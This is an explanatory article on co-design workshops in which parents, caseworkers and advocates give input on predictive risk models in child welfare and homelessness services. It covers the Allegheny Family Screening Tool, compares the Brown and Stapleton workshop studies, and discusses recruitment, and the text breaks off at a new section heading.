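# Co-design workshops for algorithmic decision tools: how affected people and frontline workers take part, and what limits their input

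## What are co-design workshops for decision tools, and why are they held?

A co-design workshop is a structured session in which people outside the technical team help decide what a tool should do and how. The tools are statistical models that public agencies, hospitals and charities consult before taking actions such as investigating a family, offering someone a flat or sending a patient home. Participants include affected people, meaning those the tool helps to make decisions about, such as parents under investigation; frontline workers, who use the tool or carry out its results; and advocates, who speak for or support affected people and have often been through the same system. Most of the studies that shaped the practice date from 2019 to 2024, and many concern child welfare and homelessness services in the United States.

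A teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, might call the county's child protection hotline to report that a seven-year-old boy comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the statutory definition of abuse, but most reports allege neglect, and the county may choose whether to investigate those. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps that follow. A call screener reads the allegation, looks up the household in the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that in most cases displays a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). The screener recommends closing the report or investigating it, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Investigators visit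 the home and talk to teachers and relatives, and the family may wait up to 60 days for the result. In severe cases, a court removes the child.

Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners made the same choice from the same records without a score. They had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not check whether they had looked at the records.

### How old records become a score

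The Allegheny tool is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that turns records about a person or family into a score for the likelihood of some later event. It differs from the language models that some agencies now use to draft or summarise case notes. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built its second version, and the steps are much the same for other predictive risk models.

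The builders start with past cases with known outcomes. In Allegheny, they had 82,211 records, each for one child named in one report between April 2010 and July 2014, and they kept the 45,801 that the county had investigated. They attached 451 variables to each record. These covered the ages of the people in the household, the allegation, earlier reports, months in the county jail, juvenile probation, use of mental health services, and details from the birth record, such as the mother's education and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the delivery. Race was not among the predictors.

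The builders then chose an event to predict. The county cares about serious abuse and neglect, but no database reliably records them. The builders therefore used a proxy outcome, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of what people care about. Their proxy was a court-ordered removal from home within two years of the report.

To train the model, the builders then used 70% of the records to find the weights that best predicted which children courts later removed from their homes. They settled on LASSO regression, which drops variables that add little, and it kept 126 of the 451. They tested the model on the other 30% of the records, which they had kept out of training. Given a random case that ended in removal and a random case that did not, the model scores the removal higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

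Finally, the weighted sum is converted into a score from 1 to 20 for the screener. Each score covers five per cent of the scored records, so a 20 means "in the top twentieth". About 55% of the cases with a score of 20 ended in removal, so even the highest score does not mean that removal is certain.

A separate policy determines what the agency does with the score, and Allegheny's is fairly forceful. The highest score among the children applies to the whole household. If it exceeds 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default and writes down why. In the 2019 figures, this protocol covered 24% of reports. The program recommended closing another 4%, and for the remaining 72% the screener saw the score and had full discretion. The investigators who visit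 the family never see the score.

### A thousand calls

An invented example illustrates what such a model gets right and wrong. Suppose a hotline takes 1,000 calls, and 100 of them end in a child's removal within two years. The tool marks 200 calls as high risk, and 60 of those end in removal. The other 140 marked calls do not, and the remaining 40 removals follow calls that the tool did not mark.

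| | Removal within two years | No removal | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not marked | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All calls | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Removal is six times as common among marked families (60 in 200, or 30%) as among unmarked ones (40 in 800, or 5%), and someone selling the tool could cite this in its favor. A parent with a mark against her name could answer, also correctly, that seven in ten marked families never lose a child. The agency can reduce the 40 removals among unmarked families by marking more calls, but then the number of families marked without losing a child, now 140, will grow. No one can determine from statistics how many needless investigations one caught removal is worth.

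The real figures are similar. In the test records of Vaithianathan and colleagues, the tool flagged about a quarter of reports as high-risk. Slightly under half of the flagged reports ended in removal, and they accounted for slightly more than half of all removals. Per 1,000 reports, roughly 125 to 140 flagged families had no removal, and roughly 90 to 100 removals were from unflagged families. The county had investigated all these reports, so removals were more common among them than among calls in general.

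Removal is an imperfect measure of abuse because it depends on what officials do. An investigator has to find grounds for it and a judge has to order it. A child whose injuries nobody reports counts as "no removal", and a child whom a court removes mainly because the family has nowhere fit to live counts the same as one whom a parent has beaten. The 60 may therefore include children who were not abused, and the 140 may not all be false alarms. Some of the 140 may have come to harm unseen, and an investigation may have helped others early enough that nobody needed to remove them.

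The tool's builders concede that true rates of maltreatment are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", and they accept as valid the worry that the model predicts how the institution responds rather than the danger to the child. To check, they linked the scores to hospital records, which do not depend on the child welfare office. Children flagged as high-risk had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury. This is decent evidence that the score reflects more than the institution's response, though the link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). They also ran a placebo test with cancer, which a risk score for abuse should not predict. The link to cancer was not statistically significant for all children together, but it was for non-Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.68, slightly above the figure for abusive injuries in the same group.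 So at least for non-Black children, the score may partly reflect general ill health or contact with hospitals.

Public descriptions of the tool tend to leave out the proxy. A county report, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), correctly gives the target as the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order a child's removal. The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the same score as the estimated likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A parent who reads only the web page will not learn that the score predicts a court's decision.

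### Three reasons to involve people, three kinds of workshop

Someone has to decide whether to use a score at all and, if so, which event to predict, where to set the cut-off and what policy to attach to it. The technical team has no special authority on any of these choices. The usual arguments for involving other people are that they know things the team does not, that they have a right to a say, and that they will trust and accept the result more readily. Organisers often give all three reasons together, but each leads to a different kind of workshop.

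Allegheny's own tool illustrates the argument from knowledge. Its first version contained a second model, which predicted whether a family would be reported again after the county had closed a report about them. Screening staff increasingly found that calls with high scores on this model did not look like cases for investigation. A plausible explanation is that parents in a custody fight may repeatedly call the hotline about each other. The model also tended to over-represent Black children, and the hospital comparison suggested that it added nothing, so Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped it. The staff's doubts were only one of several reasons, but they concerned the proxy outcome, a part of the model that outsiders seldom get to discuss. An agency that holds a workshop to gain knowledge should recruit people who have seen different parts of the system, show them concrete cases and ask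 them where the score would mislead. The workshop succeeds if the team learns something and the tool changes, even if the agency keeps every decision to itself.

If parents instead have a right to a say because the state can take their children through a process that includes the score, that right does not depend on whether they improve the model. The workshop has to take place before the agency signs a contract, and its agenda has to include the option of not building or using the tool at all. Choosing who attends becomes a matter of representation, because it is not clear that a handful of parents can speak for thousands. The organisers also need someone in the room, or a written agreement, to tie the outcome to the agency's decision.

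A workshop meant to build trust can take place after the tool is finished. Staff explain the tool, answer questions and note worries, and success is measured by how people feel about it afterwards. This kind of workshop is the most open to participation-washing, which means using the fact that people were consulted to make a decision look more legitimate than it is. But acceptance is a respectable aim in itself. The first Allegheny model ignored the allegation in the call, which screeners had always relied on, and the builders added it to the second version partly because leaving it out might have made the score less credible to staff. And if a tool does improve on unaided judgment, distrust of it can do harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction, up to 2019. At first, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely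 to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The tool narrowed that gap by about 3 points and the gap in removals by nearly half. The finding is not conclusive, because two of the three researchers helped to build the tool and their measure of correct and mistaken decisions again rests on removals. Still, it is a reason not to assume that keeping a score out of use is automatically the safe choice.

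One way to identify a workshop's purpose is to ask what would happen if participants concluded that the tool should not exist. Organisers who want to learn from participants would weigh that conclusion against other findings. Organisers who believe participants have a right to a say in the tool would owe them a decision, or at least a public answer. If the organisers wanted participants to accept the tool, the workshop would have failed.

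### From union clubs to the ladder of participation

Co-design workshops grew out of participatory design, a tradition of giving the people affected by a technology a say in its design. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories to plan and monitor work. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with researchers, including the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, to find out what this meant for its members. The plan at first was to study the systems and write reports, but the project changed so that local union clubs investigated the systems in their own plants and worked out what to demand of management, with the researchers' support. Swedish and Danish projects followed, including the union-backed UTOPIA project of the 1980s.

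These researchers held that workers and managers have conflicting interests that better communication or analysis could not resolve, and they chose to side with the workers. In North America, designers also invited managers and executives, and they often asked participants about single features, whereas the Scandinavians had asked about whole systems and the work around them. A workshop today on a risk score, with parents, caseworkers and agency staff, can resemble either approach, but the participants usually lack a union that can bargain for them, which the Norwegian metalworkers had.

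Many later workshops echo the future workshop, a format from this period. The writer Robert Jungk developed it to help citizens with little influence over public planning, and Scandinavian designers borrowed it for work with computer users. After some preparation, it runs in three phases. In the critique phase, participants write down what is wrong at present in short statements that everybody can see, and group them into themes. In the fantasy phase, they turn the complaints into wishes and imagine a better state of affairs, with objections about expense or rules set aside for the moment. In the implementation phase, they pick the most promising ideas and ask what stands in the way, who could act and what to do first. In a workshop on a screening score, participants might complain that a mistake at nineteen stays on a mother's record for good, wish that records expired, and propose that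 the model exclude records older than a certain number of years. Starting with complaints lets participants define the problem, which an agency has already chosen if it opens by presenting a finished score.

People still use Sherry Arnstein's article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) to judge all such exercises. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city districts, arranged participation on eight rungs according to how much power citizens hold over the result. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win support or to adjust people's attitudes. Arnstein did not count these as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she grouped as tokenism. People receive information and give their views, and under placation a few of them may sit on a board, but officials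 still decide. The top three are partnership, in which citizens can negotiate; delegated power, in which they hold the majority of votes or a veto; and citizen control, in which they run the programme.

On Arnstein's ladder, a workshop whose organisers listen carefully but then decide alone is consultation, the fourth rung. That rating is fair if the participants have a right to a say, but less fair if the workshop was only meant to learn where a score misleads, because the ladder measures only power. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. A call screener, for example, has power over a parent but very little over the county's choice of software.

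### Where such tools stand in 2026

Ten years after Allegheny County launched its predictive risk model, such models are still uncommon in child welfare. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, "only a handful" of agencies have adopted them. FREOPP, a think tank that favours the tools, lists Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; several counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County, which began a pilot in 2021 and has since extended it countywide; and Idaho, which uses a model statewide.

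The US federal government now wants many more automated models in child welfare. The Administration for Children and Families, the federal office that funds much of the states' child welfare work, held a roundtable in December 2025 and published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, on March 5, 2026. In the brief's key points, the office calls the questionnaires that most agencies rely on slow, prone to error and barely predictive, and describes automated models as more accurate and far cheaper to run. It suggests using them well beyond the hotline, from supervising open investigations to matching children with foster carers. The office cites randomised trials and other comparisons, which offer some support. In a trial by Grimon and Mills (2022), which Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, child protection workers received access to a score at random, and access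 reduced the number of children in hospital with injuries. That outcome, unlike removal, does not depend on what a child welfare office decides. The key points do not mention involving families in the design of the models.

In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), dated May 28, the Administration for Children and Families invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to apply for three-year demonstration grants. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice dated August 13, lists the recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000, according to StateScoop, and the projects were due to start on September 30. Some will sort hotline calls, and others will handle foster placements or paperwork.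 Alex Adams, the official in charge, told StateScoop that all of the projects concern "decision support, not decision making". States without a grant can claim federal money for half of certain costs.

The grants require agencies to involve the public, at least on paper. In its call for applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families expects grantees to engage families and community stakeholders "in design and oversight", and lists "transparency and community trust" among the programme's objectives. The press announcement mentions only engagement "in implementation", which comes after the design. Applicants had to address community engagement in the part of their plan about sharing lessons with other grantees, rather than the part about designing and testing the model. Community engagement earns no points of its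 own. Of the 120 possible points, community trust is one of seven items that share 15, community engagement is one of twelve that share 25, and experience of engaging communities is one of nine that share 40. An agency that had joined, or promised to join, the administration's foster-home campaign could earn 10 points for that alone. Applications closed on July 13, less than seven weeks after the announcement, which left little time to ask families what problem a model should address.

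## What happens in a workshop with parents and caseworkers?

Two research teams held workshops with parents and child welfare workers about predictive risk models and reached different recommendations. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, reported on workshops with 83 people and looked for ways to make families more comfortable with such models, mainly through transparency and better communication. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven workshops with 35 people and concluded that child welfare agencies should not use the models at all. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova is an author of both papers. The difference matters to agencies planning their own workshops, because organisers may determine much of the outcome when they choose who sends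 the invitation and what to ask.

### Ninety minutes on Zoom

Stapleton and colleagues ran their workshops online, with four to seven people on each call, and offered $50 for the session and two short surveys. Fourteen participants said they were parents affected by the system. Twenty worked for a child welfare agency or had studied child social work. The two groups overlapped, since many of the parents had become advocates and some of the workers had been under investigation. The rest were a few lawyers, psychologists, students and service providers. Only two people knew much about the technical side of the models.

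A facilitator spent the first ten minutes on background, using two diagrams. The first showed the early decisions in a child welfare case, such as whether to investigate a family, along with which workers make them and where a model is used. The second showed how developers train a model and apply it to a new case. While explaining it, the facilitator also introduced the proxy outcome.

An hour of discussion followed, on three questions:

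1. What are the goals of an ideal system for protecting children?
2. What are the pros and cons of predictive risk models?
3. What should workers and interventions look like in an ideal system?

Only the second question mentions the models. The researchers left them out of the other two so that people could raise concerns about the agency itself. One caseworker compared the $300 to $400 a month that a mother on welfare receives in California with the $1,000 or more that a foster parent gets in her county. Her comparison is relevant to how an ideal system would treat families, and it gives the group a standard for judging the model. A facilitator working through a list of model features might well have steered her back to the topic, because the comparison is neither a pro nor a con of a risk score. One mother, who took the agency's goal to be supporting families, judged the tool by that goal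 and said she did not think it played "any role in actually supporting families".

After answering an open question about their ideal system, people may compare a real agency that uses a score with an ideal agency that doesn't need one. A county has a narrower choice, which is whether the same agency, with the same staff, should use the score. Asking about that choice would have made the hour more useful to someone who has to decide.

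For each question, participants typed comments into a shared document while the facilitators took notes. The team left the comments in place between workshops so that later groups could read and respond to them. People who never met could hold something like a conversation, and caseworkers could read a parent's comment without being on the same call. Two of the workshops were for parents only. Because comments carried over, the seven groups were not independent. If the same complaint comes up in five groups, some of that repetition may come from people reading earlier comments.

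Participants spent the last 20 minutes on a design activity that the researchers adapted from Crazy Eights, an exercise in which product designers sketch eight ideas in eight minutes. Each participant wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agency, then picked two to read out and add to a shared document. The others said whether they agreed, and the group drew up a single list without having to reach consensus. Because people write alone first, the most confident speaker cannot set the direction for everyone, and having to write four ideas makes each person think beyond their first. If all 35 participants followed the instructions, they wrote at least 140 ideas but shared only about 70. The team then coded the transcripts of all seven sessions for recurring themes.

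### A survey that may have moved more than it seems

Participants answered nearly the same survey before and after the session. Of the 32 people who responded, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes in child welfare, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. Even more people, 26, did not trust the agency to make unbiased decisions, and only one did.

Stapleton and colleagues write that the workshops did not significantly change anyone's perspective, and most participants likewise said that the session had barely changed their views. One detail in the paper's appendix is hard to square with this. On the statement about better outcomes, according to the appendix, 19 participants moved from neutral to disagreement. Only 8 people were neutral in the main result, so that result has to describe the survey after the session, and the 19 people who disagreed have to be the same 19 who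 moved. Working backwards gives this picture:

| Predictive tools will lead to better outcomes | Before the session (inferred) | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 27 | 8 |
| Disagree | 0 | 19 |

Either the appendix contains a mistake, or the group went from mostly undecided to mostly opposed in an hour and a half. Such a shift is plausible, since few participants knew much about the models beforehand and people who distrust an agency could quickly form a view of its software. A mistake is perhaps more likely, because nobody changed their answer to the neighbouring statement that the tools could help the agency make more equitable decisions. Still, the figure of 19 is weak evidence of what participants thought before they joined the call.

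Both parents and workers said that the agency punishes families more than it supports them, and they expected a model's score to bring more families into the system and keep them there longer. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the call led to an investigation and the removal of her child. She said that with a model in place, a parent would have to fight the computer system as well as the agency. Workers also worried that if a child died after a caseworker overrode a high score, the score would become evidence against the caseworker. Allegheny County requires a written reason for overrides, which could add to that worry.

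Many also thought that a model would carry existing bias forward, because poverty, neighbourhood and earlier reports all reflect how officials have treated Black and poor families. They added that a score would not remove workers' own bias, since workers keep their discretion. The researchers were surprised at how often parents and workers agreed. They suspect that the workers who volunteered were already critical of the system.

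A minority of participants saw some benefit in a model. One, who handled licensing for a department of human services, said that the system needed larger reforms but these would take years, and that a model with the right data might remove some subjective bias from decisions "in the meantime". The head of a private services agency, a child welfare administrator and a project manager made similar points. All four wanted wider changes alongside the model. The paper lists none of them as affected parents, though two had been under investigation themselves.

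### From better data to abolition

Most of the time participants talked about what they would rather have, and their suggestions fall into four kinds.

Many participants wanted to use the data to examine the agency. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that a family's six open cases showed the system had failed to help six times. In a risk model, the same six cases can count against the parents. Others proposed using records to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services, to work out what had helped families who successfully fought the agency, or to help advocates check what an agency says about a parent. An administrator and a caseworker suggested a tool for mandated reporters, the teachers, doctors and others who must by law report suspected abuse. It would advise them when not to call the hotline and where to send the family instead. The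 teacher worried about a hungry boy in dirty clothes could use it before any screening score existed.

Some participants would use a predictive risk model to direct help, such as childcare, housing or money, to families, but this idea divided the groups. A family that receives more services also meets more people who are required to report concerns about it, and one worker said that people "can't ask for help without a report". The administrator wondered whether calling families "high need" instead of "high risk" would make the idea easier to accept, but others did not want any label.

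A second set of suggestions would limit the models that agencies already use. Participants wanted rules to stop agencies from using data or tools for anything other than their original purpose. They wanted evaluations, especially of racial bias, before launch and regularly afterwards, and a larger role for affected families in decisions about policy and technology. Some proposed removing demographic details and postcodes from the models and adding a family's strengths, the services it had received and the worker who had handled the case. They also opposed handing decisions entirely to a machine. A doctoral student in one group pointed out that letting caseworkers override the tool would bring their bias back in, but forbidding overrides would leave the decision to the tool.

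Other suggestions needed little or no technology. People asked for smaller caseloads, better pay, closer supervision of new staff and decisions by teams instead of individuals. Some wanted to change the law on mandated reporting or repeal the Adoption and Safe Families Act, a 1997 federal law that sets deadlines for moving to end parents' legal rights. Several wanted to give the money directly to families; Stapleton and colleagues note that Allegheny County paid the developers of its model more than $1 million. A few wanted to return to the paper-style checklists that agencies used before predictive models. But a caseworker who had used one admitted overriding it "all the time" to get a quicker response to a case. A retired administrator, looking at a list of pros and cons, said people had made the same arguments before the checklists were introduced.

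The most radical proposal was to abolish the child welfare system and start again. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in the field, agreed that this would be best. Several parents who had criticised the system harshly disagreed and wanted it reformed and made much smaller. Opinions of the system did not predict opinions of the models. One parent wanted to reform the agency but scrap its models, while two of the workers wanted to abolish the agency but keep the tools. So distrust of an agency does not always go with refusal, the answer that a tool should not be built or used at all.

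### A home visit and a number

Brown and colleagues asked whether communities could help write guidelines for the trusted use of algorithms. Their project ran in 2018 and 2019, according to *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, a project page from Auckland University of Technology. The partners were Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California and Toi Āria, a design group at Massey University in New Zealand. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who had helped build the Allegheny tool, were among the authors. The 83 participants were families with experience of child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the team worked with a child welfare agency to support the development of a predictive risk model. The agency was not the only funder, as seed funding came from a computing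 society's programme for data-mining research.

The main method was the scenario exercise, in which participants react to a concrete imagined use of a tool. Chouldechova's (2020) slides, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, describe one in which an agency offers a young mother supportive services, such as home visits. Participants approved of the offer, then considered ways of explaining to the mother why she was getting it. They thought it would be threatening to tell her that mothers like her have a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care, and more threatening if the figure were 4 in 5. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool.

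A scenario like this one keeps the service the same and changes only the explanation, so a facilitator can see what makes parents object to the offer. Asking only about home visits would have drawn approval, and asking only about statistical tools would have drawn hostility. The number sounds like a threat because the agency telling a mother her odds of losing her child can also ask a court to take the child away. By contrast, a patient whose surgeon warns of a 1 in 5 chance of complications does not suspect the surgeon of planning them.

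This reaction is hard to turn into advice, however. An agency could conclude that it should offer the visits without mentioning the model. That would respect the participants' objection to mentioning a tool, but it would conflict with the transparency that Brown and colleagues recommend. Participants may instead have objected to the tool itself, and would have been even angrier to learn that someone had hidden it. To find out which they objected to, a facilitator has to ask, "Would you want the agency to use the tool without telling her?"

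Overall, the workshops found that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithmic decisions. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) attributes the discomfort to a "deficit-based" approach, which catalogues what is wrong with a family, and to the resulting bias and distrust. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) emphasises the remedy, which is for designers to work with agencies on systems that people find more comfortable. Both readings are fair, but the finding is better evidence for the cause of the discomfort than for the remedy. People in a workshop can explain that they dislike a score because they distrust the agency, but the workshops could not test whether they would accept the score if the agency won their trust.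 The three participants in the later study whose views of the agency and the models diverged are a reason to doubt that they would.

### The Comfort Board

In 2016 Toi Āria developed the Comfort Board, a large printed floor mat that helps a group talk about an unfamiliar use of data. Toi Āria's *The Comfort Board* describes how it works. One axis measures trust and the other benefit, each from 1 to 7, and a diagonal scale runs from "very uncomfortable" in the low corner to "very comfortable" in the high one. Participants gather round the mat, and a facilitator reads out scenarios, beginning with one close to their everyday lives. Each person stands at the point that matches how much they trust the people involved and how much benefit they expect. The facilitators then ask what would make people more comfortable.

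In the home-visit scenario, a caseworker might stand at 6 for trust and 2 for benefit because she believes the agency means well but doubts that the visits help. A mother might stand at 2 for trust and 6 for benefit because she would love help but fears that the visitor will report her. Both would come out in the middle of the diagonal, though the caseworker wants a better service and the mother wants protection from a report. A position on the mat is therefore a poor result by itself, but it is useful for getting people to explain their views, including those who would not speak up in an ordinary meeting.

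Brown and colleagues very probably used this method. Anna Brown, the first author, leads Toi Āria, which helped run the American workshops. Toi Āria's page about the board also refers readers to the 2019 paper for more on the approach. It is less certain how closely the American sessions followed the New Zealand procedure.

In New Zealand the board has had much wider use. Toi Āria's *Our Data, Our Way* recounts that a government advisory body first commissioned it to learn what would make people comfortable with organisations using their personal data. The project held 27 workshops with 379 people, and another 4,000 responded online. A Māori participant objected that the instructions in an early prototype addressed each person only as an individual, saying, "I don't see myself or my community in this." Facilitators now tell people that they may answer for their family or community as well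 as for themselves.

In the largest test on automated decisions, Toi Āria held workshops with 186 people in 2020 for the Digital Council, a ministerial advisory group. The participants listed in Toi Āria's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* included Māori and Pacific youth, blind people, women from migrant and refugee backgrounds, and young people who had been in care. New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?* describes sessions that opened with a welcome and shared food before people split into small groups. The six scenarios ranged from film recommendations to parole decisions. Mitchell Pham, who chaired the council, explains that the designers left gaps in the scenarios so that participants would feel uneasy and say in their own words what was missing.

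One scenario, close to child welfare, involved an algorithm that identifies teenagers at risk of ending up on benefits after school and refers them to local organisations for support. It drew on a tool that the Ministry of Social Development uses. A participant warned that the government's records on Māori and Pacific families would contain lies, because people who distrust its officials do not tell them the truth. In the health scenario, someone preferred an algorithm with up-to-date data to a doctor who might be tired or stressed. *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa* (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024) reports that people welcomed algorithms for fast, low-risk tasks but grew uncomfortable when the decisions were complex and could change someone's life.

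The council made seven recommendations based on the research, including funding for community groups to lead their own data projects. The council closed in late 2022, and Brown and Pendergrast report that the government did not directly implement the recommendations, though some other initiatives have taken up similar themes.

The board has one weakness that matters for the comparison with Stapleton and colleagues. Someone who would refuse a tool on any terms stands in the same low corner as someone who would accept it with better safeguards. Asking both what would raise their comfort assumes that something would. A good facilitator can write down "nothing", but the exercise still tends to draw out conditions for using a tool rather than refusals.

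### Did the sponsor and the questions decide the answers?

Stapleton and colleagues point to three differences between their study and the earlier one. They worked independently of any agency, asked whether agencies should use the models at all, and invited ideas for changes other than new algorithms. They suggest that these choices may explain why they heard new suggestions. Their participants opposed using the models, whereas the earlier team, which had asked how to make a model acceptable, received advice on doing so.

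| | Brown and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 83 | 35 |
| Publication | 2019, on workshops from 2018 | 2022 |
| Setting | United States, within a project that also covered New Zealand | Online, mainly New York and California |
| Role of an agency | Partner | None |
| Main activity | Reactions to scenarios about design choices | Open questions and a design exercise |
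| Advice | More transparency and better communication | Do not use the models; regulate them if agencies do |

There is little sign that an agency's presence made participants in the earlier study much kinder about the models. They reported low comfort, said they distrusted the system and rejected any mention of a statistical tool to a young mother. Stapleton and colleagues found their own participants' criticism sharper, especially about racism, but participants in both studies were mostly negative.

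Some participants doubted that the later study was independent. The researchers told them that no agency was running or funding it, but one participant, a psychologist and lawyer, guessed that the models' inventors were behind it and wanted to anticipate objections so they could sell more. A mother asked the lead researcher whether the work would benefit families or just his career. These two still opposed the tool, which suggests that people may speak against a tool even when they suspect its makers are behind the study.

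The facilitators' questions had a more obvious effect on what participants suggested. Participants raised caseloads, cash for families and abolition because the facilitators had asked about an ideal system and invited changes to the agency as well as to its models. People asked only about the wording of an offer of home visits are unlikely to propose repealing a federal law. Scenarios about design choices were more useful than open discussion for precise feedback, because participants identified exactly which sentence made a welcome offer seem like a threat.

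In New Zealand workshops on personal data in 2016 and automated decisions in 2020, participants using the Comfort Board asked for a clear purpose, enforceable rules, and a view of what organisations were doing. Brown and colleagues, working in another country and on another subject, also found that people wanted transparency and communication. Perhaps people everywhere want these things, but asking what would make them comfortable may also tend to bring out this sort of answer. Some of the 2020 participants went further and asked for Māori officials with equal decision-making power, and others wanted communities to help build the algorithms. A government body had paid for those workshops, so neither official sponsorship nor the board necessarily prevents people from asking for power.

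The two child welfare studies differ most in how the researchers responded to the opposition they heard. Chouldechova introduced the earlier study by warning that even a reliable tool may struggle to win public trust. On that premise, discomfort is an obstacle to remove, and Brown and colleagues accordingly advised researchers to foster positive relationships between child welfare workers and families. Stapleton and colleagues objected that such advice may alienate people whom the agency has harmed and who don't want to stay positive. Their own starting point was to side with affected communities, as the Scandinavian researchers had sided with the unions, and they drew inspiration from campaigners for abolition. Their conclusion that nobody should use the models goes beyond their evidence, which came from volunteers, a minority of whom disagreed. Each team's conclusion is close to its starting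 point, and a reader can learn more from what the participants said than from either set of recommendations.

Several other differences could explain the contrast, the most important being recruitment. Stapleton and colleagues found 23 people through emails that contacts passed along and 13 through an organisation for affected parents that also trains advocates. People who have joined such an organisation have probably thought harder and more critically about the system than most parents whom an agency investigates. In a survey of 32 people, a group of this size can change the overall result. Suppose that ten of those 13 responded and all ten disagreed that the models would improve outcomes. Of the other 22 respondents, nine would have disagreed, eight been neutral and five agreed, so opponents would be the largest group but no longer a majority. Workshops run in partnership with an agency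 may instead hear more favourable views, if the families who accept an invitation are those on reasonable terms with their caseworkers.

Participants' views also depend on place and time. Child welfare differs from county to county, and the later study drew people from many places without representing any one of them. It also included only a few people who had been in foster care or adopted as children, who may weigh leaving a child at home against removing the child quite differently from parents. Between the two studies, the campaign to abolish the child welfare system became more organised. The upEND Movement, which shares that aim, held its second annual convention in 2021. Some participants in the later workshops may have brought the campaign's arguments with them, which participants in 2018 could hardly have done in the same form.

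Two studies cannot separate these influences, because the sponsor, questions, participants, places and years all differed between them. An experiment could do so by drawing parents and caseworkers from a single list and assigning them to groups at random. The agency would invite half the groups and an independent university the other half. Within each half, some groups would discuss scenarios and others open questions. Comparing groups that had the same questions but different sponsors would isolate the effect of the sponsor, and comparing groups that had the same sponsor but different questions would isolate the effect of the questions. The analysis would have to compare groups rather than individuals, since people on a call influence one another, and the organisers would have to start each group with a blank document. Ten groups of five for each of the four combinations would make 40 workshops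 and 200 people. Paying each participant $50 would cost $10,000, about a hundredth of what Allegheny County paid the developers of its model.

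## Who should take part, and what protects them?

Organisers rarely have a list of affected people to sample from at random. In child welfare, the agency has one, but it may not be free to share it, and few parents would see an invitation as neutral if it came from an office that can ask a court to remove their children. Most organisers therefore recruit through someone who already knows the people they want to reach. That person influences who attends and sometimes how freely participants talk.

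### Who sends the invitation

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) recruited 21 people to discuss a model that ranks homeless people for housing in one US county. A county data analyst introduced the team to the supervisor of a street outreach unit, who passed the invitation to staff, four of whom took part. The team found five workers at non-profit services through public directories and community meetings. County and non-profit workers then acted as intermediaries in recruiting 12 people who were or had been homeless. Local workers and outside experts had advised this route because it relied on existing relationships.

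People who avoid both county outreach and charities probably did not hear about the study. Some of them will also have few recent county records, so the county has to score them with a questionnaire instead of the model. The invitation may also have been hard to refuse, because outreach workers run the housing assessment and a person waiting for a flat may not want to disappoint one of them. The four county staff members came from a single unit, so their supervisor could probably match some remarks to a speaker even without names.

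Stapleton and colleagues recruited through the email chain and the parents' organisation, and this also shaped their sample. Some of the emails went to teachers in schools of social work, and at least 21 of the 35 participants held or were studying for a master's degree or doctorate. The parents' organisation reached people with less formal education. A parent who was facing a first investigation, belonged to no organisation and knew no social workers was unlikely to hear of the study by either route.

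Recruiting through community groups can also miss the intended participants. *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) describes two Chicago workshops on city technology planned for lower-income Black and Latino residents. Local non-profits recruited through advertisements and word of mouth, and 55 people came. Of the 37 who filled in a form, 34 had some college education and only one gave his ethnicity as Latino. Average household income was between $60,000 and $69,000. The people who answer a non-profit's advertisement for a three-hour workshop may simply be those with the time and confidence to attend.

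Recruiting through several go-betweens prevents one organisation from choosing all the participants based on its own idea of a suitable client, though it does not make the sample representative. Organisers can also ask each go-between how many people declined and why.

### In a group or alone

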